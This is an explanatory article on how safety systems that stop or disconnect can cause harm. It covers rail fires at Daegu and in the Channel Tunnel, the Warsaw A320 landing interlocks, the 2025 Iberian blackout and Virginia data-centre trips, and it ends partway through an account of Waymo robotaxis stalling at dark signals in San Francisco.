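Removing automatic train protection (ATP) would not make trains safer. It was switched off when a train derailed at Yilan, Taiwan, in 2018. At Wenzhou, stopping a second train, D301, would have delayed its passengers but prevented the crash. Train D3115 had vanished from the screen without appearing in the next section, which was a reason to hold D301 until somebody had spoken to D3115's driver.

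### Daegu, 2003

On the morning of 18 February 2003, a man carrying flammable liquid started a fire on train 1079 as it arrived at Jungangno station on the underground railway in Daegu, South Korea. The fire spread to all six cars within two minutes. The driver did not report it immediately. Control staff saw smoke on their cameras but let another train, 1080, continue to the station and told its driver to proceed with caution.

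- About four minutes later, train 1080 stopped alongside the burning train. Its doors opened briefly and closed again, apparently to keep out the smoke.
- An automatic fire detector cut the power to both trains, so train 1080 could not leave.
- The driver made three announcements asking passengers to stay seated, while trying to reach superiors for instructions.
- Control staff eventually told the driver to shut down the train and run. The driver opened the doors, removed the master key and fled.
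- Removing the key shut down the batteries that powered the doors, which sealed the remaining passengers inside.

The fire killed 192 people, at least 79 of them in train 1080.

Cutting the power in a fire is usually sensible, because live equipment can electrocute firefighters and people escaping along the track. It made sense for train 1079, which was already burning, but it removed train 1080's best way out. The link between the key and the doors probably also had an ordinary purpose, such as shutting down a parked train, but it was disastrous when a driver left with passengers still on board.

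Control staff should have stopped Train 1080 before it reached Jungangno. Holding it at a distance from the fire would have saved its passengers, but staff missed the chance, and a few minutes later the detector held the train beside the fire.

It is hard to tell how many people would have lived if the power had stayed on. The driver was waiting for instructions and might not have left in time even with power. Getting off the train wasn't safe either, because the station had no emergency lighting or sprinklers and its ventilation was inadequate. Many people suffocated while looking for an exit in the dark. The trains' seats, floors and insulation also fed the fire and produced thick smoke.

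In August 2003, the Daegu District Court convicted both drivers of criminal negligence and sentenced the driver of train 1080 to five years in prison and the driver of train 1079 to four. The arsonist received a life sentence. The drivers made serious mistakes, but the court was judging individual negligence, so its sentences don't measure how much the equipment contributed. After the fire, officials promised emergency lighting, more exit signs and flame-resistant interiors. These changes address smoke and darkness, but would not help a train without power leave a burning station.

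### The Channel Tunnel, 1996

The Channel Tunnel between France and England has two railway tunnels, about 50 km long, and a service tunnel between them, with connecting cross-passages every 375 metres. Freight shuttles carry lorries on open-sided wagons, while the lorry drivers travel in a separate coach near the front. In 1996, the operator, Eurotunnel, had a "drive-through" policy under which a burning train was supposed to continue to the far end, where firefighters could tackle the fire in the open.

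On 18 November, a shuttle entered the tunnel from France with 31 passengers and three crew. Commercial Motor's *The Fire* (1999) gives these times:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:42 | Two guards see a fire beneath a lorry as the train passes, and report it |
| 21:49 | A detector in the tunnel sends an "unconfirmed" alarm, the first of five |
| 21:51 | The control centre tells the driver that there may be a fire |
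| 21:53 | The control centre receives a confirmed alarm |
| 21:57 | A stop lamp lights up in the driver's cab |
| 21:58 | The driver stops beside a cross-passage, in thick smoke |
| 22:01 | Smoke traps the driver in the cab and begins to enter the passengers' coach |
| 22:20 | Staff reconfigure the ventilation, and the crew can see the way to the cross-passage |
| 22:28 | French firefighters find the passengers in the service tunnel |

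Nobody died. The next day, the Transport Secretary told Parliament that eight people had gone to hospital (Hansard, 1996). Ramesh (1997) reported in *Chunnel staff at fault over train fire* that 30 lorry drivers needed hospital treatment. The larger figure may include people whom doctors only observed.

The stop lamp warned of a fault that could derail the train. The overhead line lost power four seconds after the train stopped, so the drive-through plan might have failed even without the lamp. The line might have lasted longer if the fire had kept moving beneath it, but the train still had about 31 km to go, or 19 minutes at 100 km/h. If the train had lost power on the way, it could have stopped up to 190 metres from the nearest cross-passage, so the controlled stop may have helped.

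Most of the harm came from the 22 minutes that people then spent in the smoke. The extra ventilation started late, and at first its fan blades were set wrongly. The Channel Tunnel Safety Authority, which held the official inquiry, found that staff had forgotten some emergency procedures and applied others too late or in the wrong order. Ramesh reported that the Authority blamed complex procedures and poor training. A major exercise eight days before the fire had exposed weaknesses in how Eurotunnel handled fire alerts.

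Treating the alarms as "unconfirmed" was also dangerous, because the burning train travelled deeper into the tunnel while staff waited. The guards had seen flames before the train went in. If the control centre had acted on their report immediately, it might have stopped the train outside the tunnel, where the passengers could have escaped into the open air.

### What the Channel Tunnel did next

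One of the inquiry's 36 recommendations was to abandon the drive-through policy, and Eurotunnel had done so by July 1997. A minister told Parliament that a burning freight shuttle would now make a controlled stop beside a cross-passage, so that people could walk into the service tunnel (Hansard (1997)).

The new rule worked in a fire on 21 August 2006, when people got out quickly without the train having to reach the exit. According to the official report, *Fire on HGV shuttle in the Channel Tunnel* (2007), the train stopped at 13:40 and all 34 people on board were in the service tunnel by 13:49, unhurt. In 1996, getting everyone there had taken more than 20 minutes. One fire can't prove that the rule was responsible, since fires differ and Eurotunnel had also changed its training and procedures.

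Stopping a burning train beside any cross-passage protects the people on board but can leave the fire burning far from firefighters. The 1996 Channel Tunnel fire burned through the night and badly damaged the tunnel. Hope describes Eurotunnel's later plan for stations inside the tunnel where a burning shuttle would stop and equipment would suppress the flames. Eurotunnel had built such stations by 2010, according to TunnelTalk's *Channel Tunnel fire investigation recommendations* (2016).

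On 17 January 2015, a shuttle caught fire but did not stop in any of the Channel Tunnel's firefighting stations. *Fire on board a freight shuttle in the Channel Tunnel*, an official summary, describes how the train lost power as it entered the tunnel, waited three minutes and set off again. Detectors found the fire about 20 minutes later. By the time staff could act, the train had passed the last station on its route. French firefighters did not start fighting the fire for three and a half hours. The investigators' main recommendation was to make sure that burning trains stop inside the stations, which requires staff to know about a fire while there is still a station ahead.

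### Why European trains keep moving in a tunnel fire

*Commission Regulation (EU) No 1303/2014* (2014) sets safety rules for railway tunnels in the European Union. Under its 2016 version, a train with a defect that could affect its running must stop before it enters a tunnel. If the incident happens inside the tunnel, the driver should take the train out or to the next *fire fighting point*, a place with a water supply where passengers can leave the train and reach a safe area. A train with a fire on board should leave the tunnel "whenever possible".

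The rule only works if the train can keep moving. If *d* is the distance to the exit or the next fire fighting point, and *v* is the train's speed, the train can get there if

*d* ÷ *v* < *T*,

where *T* is how long the train can keep running and protect the people on board. The regulation handles this by matching trains to tunnels:

| Type of passenger train | Greatest distance between fire fighting points | Time to cover it at 80 km/h |
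|---|---|---|
| Category A | 5 km | Just under 4 minutes |
| Category B | 20 km | 15 minutes |

Companion EU rules on rolling stock set how long each type must keep its essential functions working in a fire. On a category B train, passengers can also move to a protected area away from the fire, a fallback mode that makes *T* longer.

Passengers can defeat the plan by stopping the train themselves. Someone who sees smoke will naturally reach for the emergency handle, and if it applied the brakes directly, the train might stop far from any exit. Under the EU rules, the handle alerts the driver, who knows the route better than the passenger and can hold off the brake until the train reaches a better place. But the driver knows less about what is happening in the carriage, and holding off the brake could be the wrong choice if someone pulled the handle for another reason, such as a person trapped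 in a door. The driver therefore needs to be able to talk to the passengers.

A stop is much less dangerous without a fire. The regulation treats collisions and derailments separately from fires, because people are not escaping from heat and smoke. It doesn't consider an unplanned stop of more than ten minutes a threat in itself, but warns that passengers may panic and climb out into the tunnel. A harmless stop can therefore become dangerous if it lasts too long, and how long is too long depends partly on how well the crew keep passengers informed.

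These rules would not have settled what to do at Daegu, because the regulation excludes terrorism and leaves fire safety in underground stations to national rules.

### The safe state depends on where the train is

The EU and Channel Tunnel rules for burning trains both send people to the nearest place where they are likely to survive, although the rules seem to conflict on whether the train should stop.

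| Situation | Safe state |
|---|---|
| Signalling fault on open track | Stop, with signals protecting the train from behind |
| Defective train approaching a tunnel | Stop before the tunnel |
| Passenger train on fire in a tunnel | Continue to the exit or the next fire fighting point |
| Freight shuttle on fire in the Channel Tunnel (1997 rule) | Stop beside a cross-passage |

Several things favour stopping in the Channel Tunnel. The exit may be 20 minutes or more away, the open wagons expose the fire to the wind, and the service tunnel is never far from the train. A freight shuttle also carries only about 30 people. A full passenger train could carry many hundreds, who would take much longer to evacuate beside a fire and might have to use a walkway only 80 centimetres wide, the minimum under the EU regulation.

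Designers therefore can't use the same safe state for a train everywhere. They need a rule based on the train's position, its condition and the distance to the next refuge. But a system with such a rule can also determine its position incorrectly, as happened on an Airbus in Poland.

### Warsaw, 1993

An airliner slows down after landing mainly with spoilers, thrust reversers and wheel brakes. Spoilers rise from the wings to reduce lift and press the wheels onto the runway, while thrust reversers redirect the engines' thrust forwards. Fully extending the spoilers just above the runway, or using reverse thrust in flight, could cause a crash, so interlocks keep these systems off until the aircraft has landed.

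On the Airbus A320 that flew as Lufthansa 2904, the computers recognised a landing from the main landing gear:

- The spoilers would extend if the shock absorbers on both sides were compressed, or if the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots.
- The reversers would deploy only if the shock absorbers on both sides were compressed.

Each shock absorber needed a load of at least 6,300 kg. Both sides had to register the landing, so either side alone could block the reversers. The wheel brakes had a separate condition, also based on wheel speed.

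On 14 September 1993, the flight landed in heavy rain as a storm front crossed Warsaw airport. The pilots had heard warnings of windshear, a sudden change in wind, and were flying about 20 knots faster than usual. They banked slightly to the right to counter a crosswind, but the wind had shifted and was now mostly behind them. The right wheels touched down first. The timings come from Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994):

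| Time (UTC) | Distance along the runway | Ground speed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:33:48 | 770 m | 170 knots | Right main wheels touch down |
| 15:33:52 | 1,113 m | 164 knots | Reverser levers are at full, with no effect |
| 15:33:57 | 1,525 m | 154 knots | Left main wheels touch down, which releases the interlock |
| 15:33:59 | 1,680 m | 148 knots | Spoilers are fully extended |
| 15:34:02 | 1,900 m | 132 knots | Reversers reach full power |
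| 15:34:19 | 2,800 m | 72 knots | Aircraft runs off the end of the runway |

The wheel brakes took effect 13 seconds after the first touchdown, according to *The A320 Accident in Warsaw*, a summary by a research group at Bielefeld University. The tyres were probably sliding on a film of water. Three seconds after leaving the runway, the aircraft hit an embankment and caught fire. Two of the 70 people on board died, a pilot and a passenger.

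During the nine seconds between the two touchdowns, the aircraft used up about 755 metres of runway. Would it have stopped in time without the delay? The investigators put its average deceleration during the ground roll at about 2.1 metres per second squared. It first touched down at 87.5 metres per second, and the stopping distance is

*v*² ÷ 2*a* = 87.5² ÷ (2 × 2.1) ≈ 1,820 metres.

Adding this distance to the 770 metres of runway already behind the aircraft puts the stop at about 2,590 metres, some 210 metres before the end of the runway. The speeds in the investigators' data imply a slightly lower deceleration, which would cut the margin to less than 100 metres. Without the interlock's delay, the aircraft would probably have stopped on the runway, but the delay mattered only because the landing had left so little room.

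The crew could also have avoided the accident. The tailwind at touchdown was about 18 knots, above the aircraft's limit of 10, and the cockpit display showed the wind. The investigators estimated that the excess ground speed lengthened the landing roll by around 40%. They also concluded that the crew could still have gone around for another attempt. They named the crew's decisions as the cause, and the design of the braking systems and gaps in the operating manual as contributing factors.

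The designers had chosen different safe states for the air and the ground. This was sensible, but the computers had to use the load on the wheels to infer whether the aircraft was on the ground. In a fast, banked landing on a wet runway, that signal came late, and the pilots could not override the spoiler and reverser interlocks. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw recommended that Airbus study a way for crews to use both systems in an emergency without meeting the usual conditions. Such a control would have helped at Warsaw, but it would also have let a crew use the systems by mistake in the air.

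## How did protective disconnections help black out Spain and Portugal?

The interlock at Warsaw delayed the braking of one aircraft, but on a power grid, many local stops can add up to a much larger failure. On 28 April 2025, a series of Spanish power plants disconnected themselves within half a minute, and all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. More than 50 million people were without electricity, for as long as 16 hours in some parts of Spain, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026).

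ENTSO-E, the European association of grid operators, convened a panel of 49 experts to investigate the blackout. Its briefing on the panel's findings, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), describes it as Europe's first blackout from excessive voltage. The panel found no single cause. The disconnections turned a local problem into a national one, but the voltage was already rising when they began.

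### Why a generator disconnects itself

Excessive voltage can break down the insulation in a transformer and destroy electronics. Overvoltage protection is a relay that trips if the voltage passes a threshold, usually after a set delay so that it doesn't react to brief spikes, which are common on a healthy grid.

Plant owners have good reason to favour trips, since an unnecessary one loses them some sales, while a ruined transformer can take months to replace. Most of the harm from an unnecessary trip falls on other people, who rely on the plant to help keep the grid stable.

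Part of that help is *reactive power*, the energy that moves back and forth between lines and equipment in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Engineers measure it in megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr). Supplying reactive power raises the local voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Many of the plants that tripped had been absorbing it.

### A margin of five kilovolts at most

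Most of Europe runs its 400-kilovolt (kV) grid between 380 and 420 kV. Spain allowed up to 435 kV but required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they had entered service. Some plants were therefore allowed to disconnect as soon as the voltage exceeded the permitted maximum, and others once it was more than 5 kV above it.

The measures that stopped two oscillations in power flows also pushed the voltage towards the limit. The first oscillation began at 12:03, and the panel traced it to unstable power electronics in southern Spain. The second began at 12:19 and was a known pattern in which distant parts of the European grid swing against each other. Spanish and French operators stopped both by reducing exports and reconnecting lines within Spain.

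The operators had other ways to lower the voltage, but these were slow. Shunt reactors are large coils that absorb reactive power, and staff had disconnected some of them while the voltage was low during the oscillations. By 12:32, about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, and staff had to switch in the rest by hand. The grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had also asked a gas plant in Andalusia to start, but the plant would need about an hour and a half to do so.

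### From the first trip to the blackout

The panel's timeline, with the final time from Digital Substation (2026), runs as follows:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW, and smaller ones lose another 208 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW of wind and solar power |
| 12:33:16 | Two substations near Badajoz lose 727 MW of solar power |
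| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Another 928 MW of wind and solar power disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnects |
| 12:33:29 | The blackout is complete |

The three groups of trips removed 2,010 MW of generation, equal to about 8% of the 25,638 MW of demand that Spain later lost. Only 22 seconds passed between the Granada trip and the loss of synchronism, too little time for anyone to diagnose the problem and switch in enough reactors by hand.

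### Why each disconnection raised the voltage

A shortage of generation normally makes people think of low voltage, but losing these plants had the opposite effect:

1. A plant trips and stops absorbing reactive power, so the voltage nearby rises.
2. The power it was sending to distant cities stops flowing, which leaves the transmission lines more lightly loaded. Lightly loaded lines produce more reactive power than they absorb, and the voltage rises again.
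3. Some rooftop solar panels trip because of the high voltage. Their owners draw power from the grid instead, which changes the flows and reduces the load on some transmission lines further.
4. The voltage passes the trip threshold at other plants, and the sequence repeats.

The second step follows from how a line works. For each of its conductors, the net reactive power it produces is roughly

*Q* = *BV*² − *XI*²,

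where *V* is the voltage, *I* is the current, and *B* and *X* are fixed properties of the line. If the current falls, the line absorbs less. If the voltage rises, it produces more, so the effect feeds itself.

Most Spanish renewable plants also ran at a *fixed power factor*, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. When large plants cut output in the minute before the first trip, they absorbed less reactive power just as the grid needed them to absorb more.

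The plants need not have been absorbing much reactive power. If they absorbed 0.2 MVAr for every megawatt they generated, for example, the three groups of trips would have removed about 400 MVAr of absorption. Three of Red Eléctrica's 150-MVAr reactors could have absorbed that much, but not the extra reactive power from the lines as well. Spain had spare reactors but no automatic system to connect them.

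A simple model shows when such a cascade stops. Suppose that every megawatt lost causes another *g* megawatts to trip. If *g* is less than 1, an initial loss *P* grows to a total of

*P* ÷ (1 − *g*)

and stops there. With *g* at 0.5, losing 355 MW would lead to a total loss of 710 MW, which a large grid can usually survive. If *g* is 1 or more, the cascade continues until something else intervenes. The losses in Spain grew from 355 to 727 to 928 MW, which fits a *g* above 1, though other things were also raising the voltage. Higher trip thresholds reduce *g*, and so does faster voltage control.

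Spain and Portugal had an automatic defence plan, which cuts off some customers when generation runs short and the grid's frequency falls. It worked as designed but could not counter rising voltage. It may have pushed the voltage higher, because cutting off customers reduces the load on the lines. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), a study by a US research institute for the power companies Iberdrola and Endesa, notes that such schemes sometimes worsen high voltage.

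### Plants that tripped too early

Some of the plants should have stayed connected. The panel found overvoltage relays with thresholds below the required voltage, and others that tripped instantly, with no delay to let a spike pass. Some relays measured the voltage at a point where it could be higher than at the plant's connection to the grid. The Granada relay, for example, was on the 220 kV side of a transformer that served several plants, according to Enlit World, so when it tripped, it disconnected all of them.

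Digital Substation counts ten or more trips that broke the rules, and Red Eléctrica (2026) counts at least nine. The true number could be higher. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel as saying it could not explain some trips because the plants' owners had no fault recordings. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* reports that the panel could not establish the cause of most of the trips in the final seconds. The share of the 2,010 MW lost to wrong settings is therefore unknown.

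Correct settings would have slowed the cascade and might have stopped it. But the voltage was still climbing, and plants with correct settings would have started to trip once it passed 435 or 440 kV. Whether the delay would have been long enough depends on what could have lowered the voltage before then, and operators had to switch the reactors manually.

Rooftop solar installations below 1 MW also tripped in large numbers, and neither Red Eléctrica nor the local network companies could monitor or control most of them. Net demand on local networks rose by about 317 MW in the minute before the Granada trip, and the panel could only partly attribute this rise to rooftop solar.

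There was a warning six days before the blackout of 28 April, when high voltage disconnected several installations. Some of the same plants were among the first to trip in the blackout. The panel recommends that operators investigate every unexpected trip, even when nothing else goes wrong. This is sound advice, because a false block that happens when the grid is otherwise normal reveals a bad setting while doing little harm.

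### The grid operator and the generators blame each other

Red Eléctrica denies any fault. It points out that the grid's voltage was within the permitted range when the nine plants tripped. It also argues that it had planned for the sudden loss of any one component, which is the industry standard, and that the grid could not have been expected to survive the loss of nine at once. It adds that several conventional power stations absorbed less reactive power than the rules required, and that there was no blackout in the panel's simulations when they absorbed more.

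Marina Serrano, president of the power companies' association AELEC, argued at a parliamentary inquiry in June 2026 that the 5 kV margin was too small and that Red Eléctrica ran the system with too few conventional plants (Congreso de los Diputados, 2026). Red Eléctrica had decided it needed ten for voltage control. One became unavailable the evening before the blackout, and Red Eléctrica did not replace it, though Serrano says other plants in the south were available.

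Both sides rely on the finding that more capacity to absorb reactive power would have prevented the collapse. They disagree about whether the running plants should have absorbed more or whether more plants should have been running, and both could be true. Red Eléctrica is right that the voltage was within limits, but those limits were the problem Serrano describes. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports a reading of 435.4 kV at one of the Badajoz trips, which may already have included the effect of the trip. At that voltage, the rules allowed some plants to disconnect and required others to stay on.

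The nine-failure defence is weaker than it sounds because planning for one failure at a time assumes that failures are mostly independent. Here, the same rise in voltage reached many relays with similar settings, so the failures were not independent.

Spain's competition and energy regulator, the CNMC, has opened proceedings against the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, and against plants belonging to Endesa, Iberdrola, Naturgy, Repsol and others, according to Ara's *Competition points to Red Eléctrica for its role during the blackout* (2026). The regulator suspects that some breaches lasted a long time.

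Much of the public argument has been about renewable energy. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), by British energy researchers, rejects the claims that too much renewable power or too little inertia caused the collapse. Inertia is the resistance to changes in frequency that heavy spinning generators provide. In the panel's simulations, more inertia would not have kept Spain connected to Europe. The way renewable plants controlled their voltage mattered, but the plants were following Spanish rules.

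### Ride-through rules

A *ride-through* rule requires equipment to stay connected through a short disturbance. It sets the voltages, and often the frequencies, that the equipment must tolerate and the minimum time for each. The equipment may disconnect only if the disturbance is larger or lasts longer. In effect, the rule limits when equipment may fail closed, because its owner has no reason to consider the harm that disconnecting it does to everyone else.

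Four voltages need to be in the right order:

normal operating limit < ride-through limit ≤ trip setting < damage limit.

In Spain, the first gap was between zero and 5 kV. The panel recommends that Spain adopt the European operating limit of 420 kV, which would widen the gap to between 15 and 20 kV without any change to the plants. It also recommends ride-through rules for small solar installations, checks on relay settings, automatic control of reactors, and voltage control that responds to the grid instead of a fixed power factor. By April 2026, plants with 12.5 gigawatts of capacity were providing a new voltage control service, according to Red Eléctrica's *28 de abril, un año después* (2026). Renewable, cogeneration and waste plants accounted for 4.5 gigawatts of that capacity.

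The last gap, between the trip setting and the damage limit, is why regulators should not ban trips altogether. A generator that never disconnects can burn out and then be unavailable for the restart. Blunt and Hiller (2026) warn in *A New Threat to Power Grids* that a severe imbalance between supply and demand can make power plants fail, leading to blackouts and difficult repairs. Spain restored its transmission grid by about 4:00 the next morning, but this could have taken weeks in some areas if dozens of transformers had been wrecked.

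So the argument is about where to set the threshold and the delay. A plant that trips at 436 kV when its equipment can tolerate 450 kV gives up 14 kV of margin that the grid could have used. If the equipment can fail at 440 kV, the owner is right to resist a stricter rule, and the grid operator must keep the voltage lower.

### Data centres in Virginia

Customers can also disconnect at the same time. At 07:56 on 22 July 2026, a conductor came loose on a 230 kV line in northern Virginia, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres. The line's protection worked correctly and cleared the fault in two or three cycles, about a twentieth of a second at most, but data centres still switched to their backup power.

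PJM, which runs the region's grid, describes two waves of disconnections. The first removed 2,970 MW of demand. With less power flowing, the voltage rose and caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 MW, a little less than the sum of the two waves, and calls the event the largest of its kind on its system. Earlier events in July 2024 and February 2025 each removed about 1,500 MW.

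The line's breakers automatically tried to reconnect it several times, as designed, and each attempt briefly disturbed the voltage again. The preliminary timeline that accompanies Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, puts the first loss of demand 24 seconds after the original fault and three seconds after one of these attempts. The data centres may have tolerated a single dip but not a series of them.

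Switching to backup power was a good fallback for the data centres' customers because the servers could keep running, but it left the grid with a sudden surplus equal to almost 4% of PJM's demand. Frequency rose to 60.092 hertz, above the normal 60, and PJM had to reduce generation quickly. PJM brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, and the data centres returned to grid power within half an hour.

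Virginia had the same feedback as Spain, in which high voltage caused disconnections that raised the voltage further. It had no blackout, partly because other equipment lowered the voltage. Nearby generators absorbed more reactive power, operators switched in reactors, and capacitor banks, which supply reactive power, tripped automatically on high voltage. Disconnecting capacitors lowers the voltage, whereas disconnecting solar plants in Spain raised it, so designers need to know what a device is doing for the grid before deciding that disconnecting it is safe.

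### What North American rules now require

NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, investigated the 2024 event. It found that the data centres' own protection, rather than the utilities' equipment, had disconnected all of the lost demand, according to Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers From Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) notes that NERC has analysed numerous such losses since 2022, which planning studies had not predicted.

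On 4 May 2026, eleven weeks before the Virginia event, NERC issued its highest level of alert. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) lists seven "essential actions" for grid companies. They include obtaining data centres' protection settings, testing how the sites respond to faults, and working with their owners to improve ride-through "up to equipment capability limitations", a limit that recognises the owners' legitimate interest in protecting their equipment. Grid companies had to report on their progress by 3 August, but NERC cannot penalise them for not taking the actions.

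Binding rules are coming in stages. In July, the US energy regulator FERC ordered NERC to submit its first standards for data centres and similar sites by 31 December 2026. These will cover connection requirements and the data that owners must provide, but not a minimum ride-through requirement, which PJM expects to follow in 2027. NERC's draft registration rules would apply to sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more, up from 20 MW and 60 kV in the version NERC described in May. The higher threshold would exempt smaller sites from registration, but Spain's rooftop panels show that small units can matter if enough of them respond in the same way.

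Texas already has a model for the ride-through standard. *Large Load Risk* (Henry, 2026) reports that a NERC working group has proposed the Texas grid operator's rule as a baseline, with stricter local versions where studies show a need. The rule also limits how quickly sites may return to normal consumption, because thousands of megawatts reconnecting at once would disturb the grid again.

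## What happened when driverless cars stopped and waited for a human answer?

Driverless cars running the same software can all respond to a disturbance in the same way, as the data centres in Virginia did when they disconnected together. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and hundreds of robotaxis belonging to Alphabet's Waymo reached traffic lights that had gone dark. Some stopped and waited for a remote worker to confirm that they could go. The workers could not keep up, and cars stood in junctions and traffic lanes for minutes at a time.

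### How the cars came to stop

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, so they stop and take their turn. Sometimes a car also sends a "confirmation check" to a remote worker, who can tell it whether to proceed but doesn't steer it. This escalates the decision to a person, and the car fails closed by staying stopped until somebody answers. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment.

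The times below come from Smart Cities Dive (2025); Waymo's filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (2026); SFMTA's response, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026); and Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:09 pm | The power cut begins |
| 2:20 pm | The first fire crew reaches the substation and finds a Waymo blocking traffic |
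| About 3 pm | Waymo starts returning cars to its depot because some of its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests rise well above their usual level |
| 5:28 pm | City staff call Waymo's hotline about a car blocking an ambulance |
| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers call the hotline about a car blocking the way to a fire |
| 5:46 pm | The mayor texts Waymo's co-chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine |
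| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 pm | Reports of problem cars reach their peak |
| 8:24 pm | The co-chief executive texts the mayor that all locations are clear |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and staff had to retrieve it after the rest. Some accounts, including one from SFCTA, the county's transport authority, wrongly reported the 1,593 stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the average was about two stops per car. The count also includes stops in ordinary traffic jams.

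The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had been at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than one long stop for every four crossings. According to Waymo, the cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first few hours. Waymo's confirmation checks worked while there were few requests, but failed when too many cars needed an answer at once.

### Which emergency crews the cars delayed

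SFMTA found three cases in the fire department's dispatch records:

- **The substation fire.** Firefighters had to move a Waymo so that more crews could reach the fire that had caused the power cut.
- **An ambulance.** Dispatchers sent it out at 5:14 pm, and a disabled Waymo stopped it on the way. Staff called the hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
- **A fire near Grant Avenue.** The first crew arrived within four minutes, but a Waymo blocked an additional one. A dispatcher who called for help was still on hold at 5:53, 21 minutes after the city had first told driverless car companies to avoid the area.

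The backlog probably didn't cause the first delay, which happened more than two and a half hours before requests surged. The second delay is the most serious. Forty minutes would be far too long for someone in cardiac arrest, but SFMTA doesn't give the patient's condition or say whether another crew arrived first. It reports no death or injury from any of the three delays.

The city's emergency dispatchers also lost time. On a day when 911 calls were about 40% above average, they spent two hours and 36 minutes on 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency crews, the crews' main way of getting a car released. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. According to SFCTA, Waymo explained at a hearing in March 2026 that the surge in cars' requests for help had slowed the hotline as well.

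SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stopped Waymos blocked public transport, and one delayed a vehicle by 41 minutes. The true numbers are probably higher because staff put their work before paperwork. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved by hand, while the city's records show at least four such incidents. But the power cut would have jammed the streets even without robotaxis, and SFMTA acknowledges that the two effects are hard to separate.

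Much of the alarm at the time was about what could have happened, which is a good reason to plan but not evidence of harm on 20 December. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, asked what thousands of stopped robotaxis would do after an earthquake. SFMTA worries about gas fires and blocked evacuation routes. Other experts suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection to the remote workers, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), but Waymo later attributed the delays to the backlog. A lost connection would be worse than a backlog because adding workers would not help.

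### How a backlog grows

A simple calculation shows how quickly remote workers can fall behind. The numbers are illustrative and are not Waymo's.

Suppose that 20 workers each clear two requests a minute, or 40 a minute between them. If 60 requests arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request has to wait 15 minutes for an answer. In general, if *a* requests arrive each minute and the workers can clear *s*, then after *t* minutes

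backlog = (*a* − *s*) × *t*, and wait = backlog ÷ *s*.

Small changes in either rate make a large difference:

| Workers | Requests a minute | Backlog after 30 minutes | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 600 cars | 15 minutes |
| 25 | 60 | 300 cars | 6 minutes |
| 20 | 50 | 300 cars | 7.5 minutes |
| 20 | 30 | None | Almost none |

Extra workers need to start early. If ten more start after half an hour, the team can clear 60 requests a minute, which only stops the backlog from growing. The queue stays at 600 cars, so a new request still waits ten minutes.

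The model leaves out two opposing effects. A waiting car doesn't send new requests, so a real backlog levels off once much of the fleet is stuck. But stopped cars cause congestion, which can leave other cars needing help. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so workers might have to release particular cars first. Smith also suspects that the industry's systems for sorting and assigning requests are inadequate, which could make delays longer than the shortage of workers alone would.

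The order in which workers answer stopped cars matters because some cars do much more harm than others while they wait. One may be on a quiet side street and another in front of a fire engine. If workers answer in order of arrival, both wait 15 minutes. The same number of workers may be able to cut the fire engine's wait to less than a minute if they can identify the few cars blocking emergency crews and answer those first.

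### Why average staffing figures mislead

A fleet of 1,000 cars that each needed help once every two hours, at random times, would make about eight requests a minute. Twenty workers would be busy only about a fifth of the time, and a manager might reasonably conclude that there were too many. If the power then failed, and each car reached a dark traffic signal every five minutes and requested help at three out of ten, the same fleet would make 60 requests a minute.

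The average was accurate, but it depended on the cars needing help at different times. The power cut gave every car the same problem at once. A company therefore has to staff for the worst shared event it can foresee, or reduce the number of answers its cars need during one.

Waymo told the hearing that it had about 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Whether one operator for every 43 cars is enough depends on the number of requests and how long each one takes. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* made a similar point in objecting to a draft law that would have required one remote worker for every three cars. The objection is sound, but a rule based on average requests per hour would not have addressed the problem in San Francisco either.

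### Was it a failure of management?

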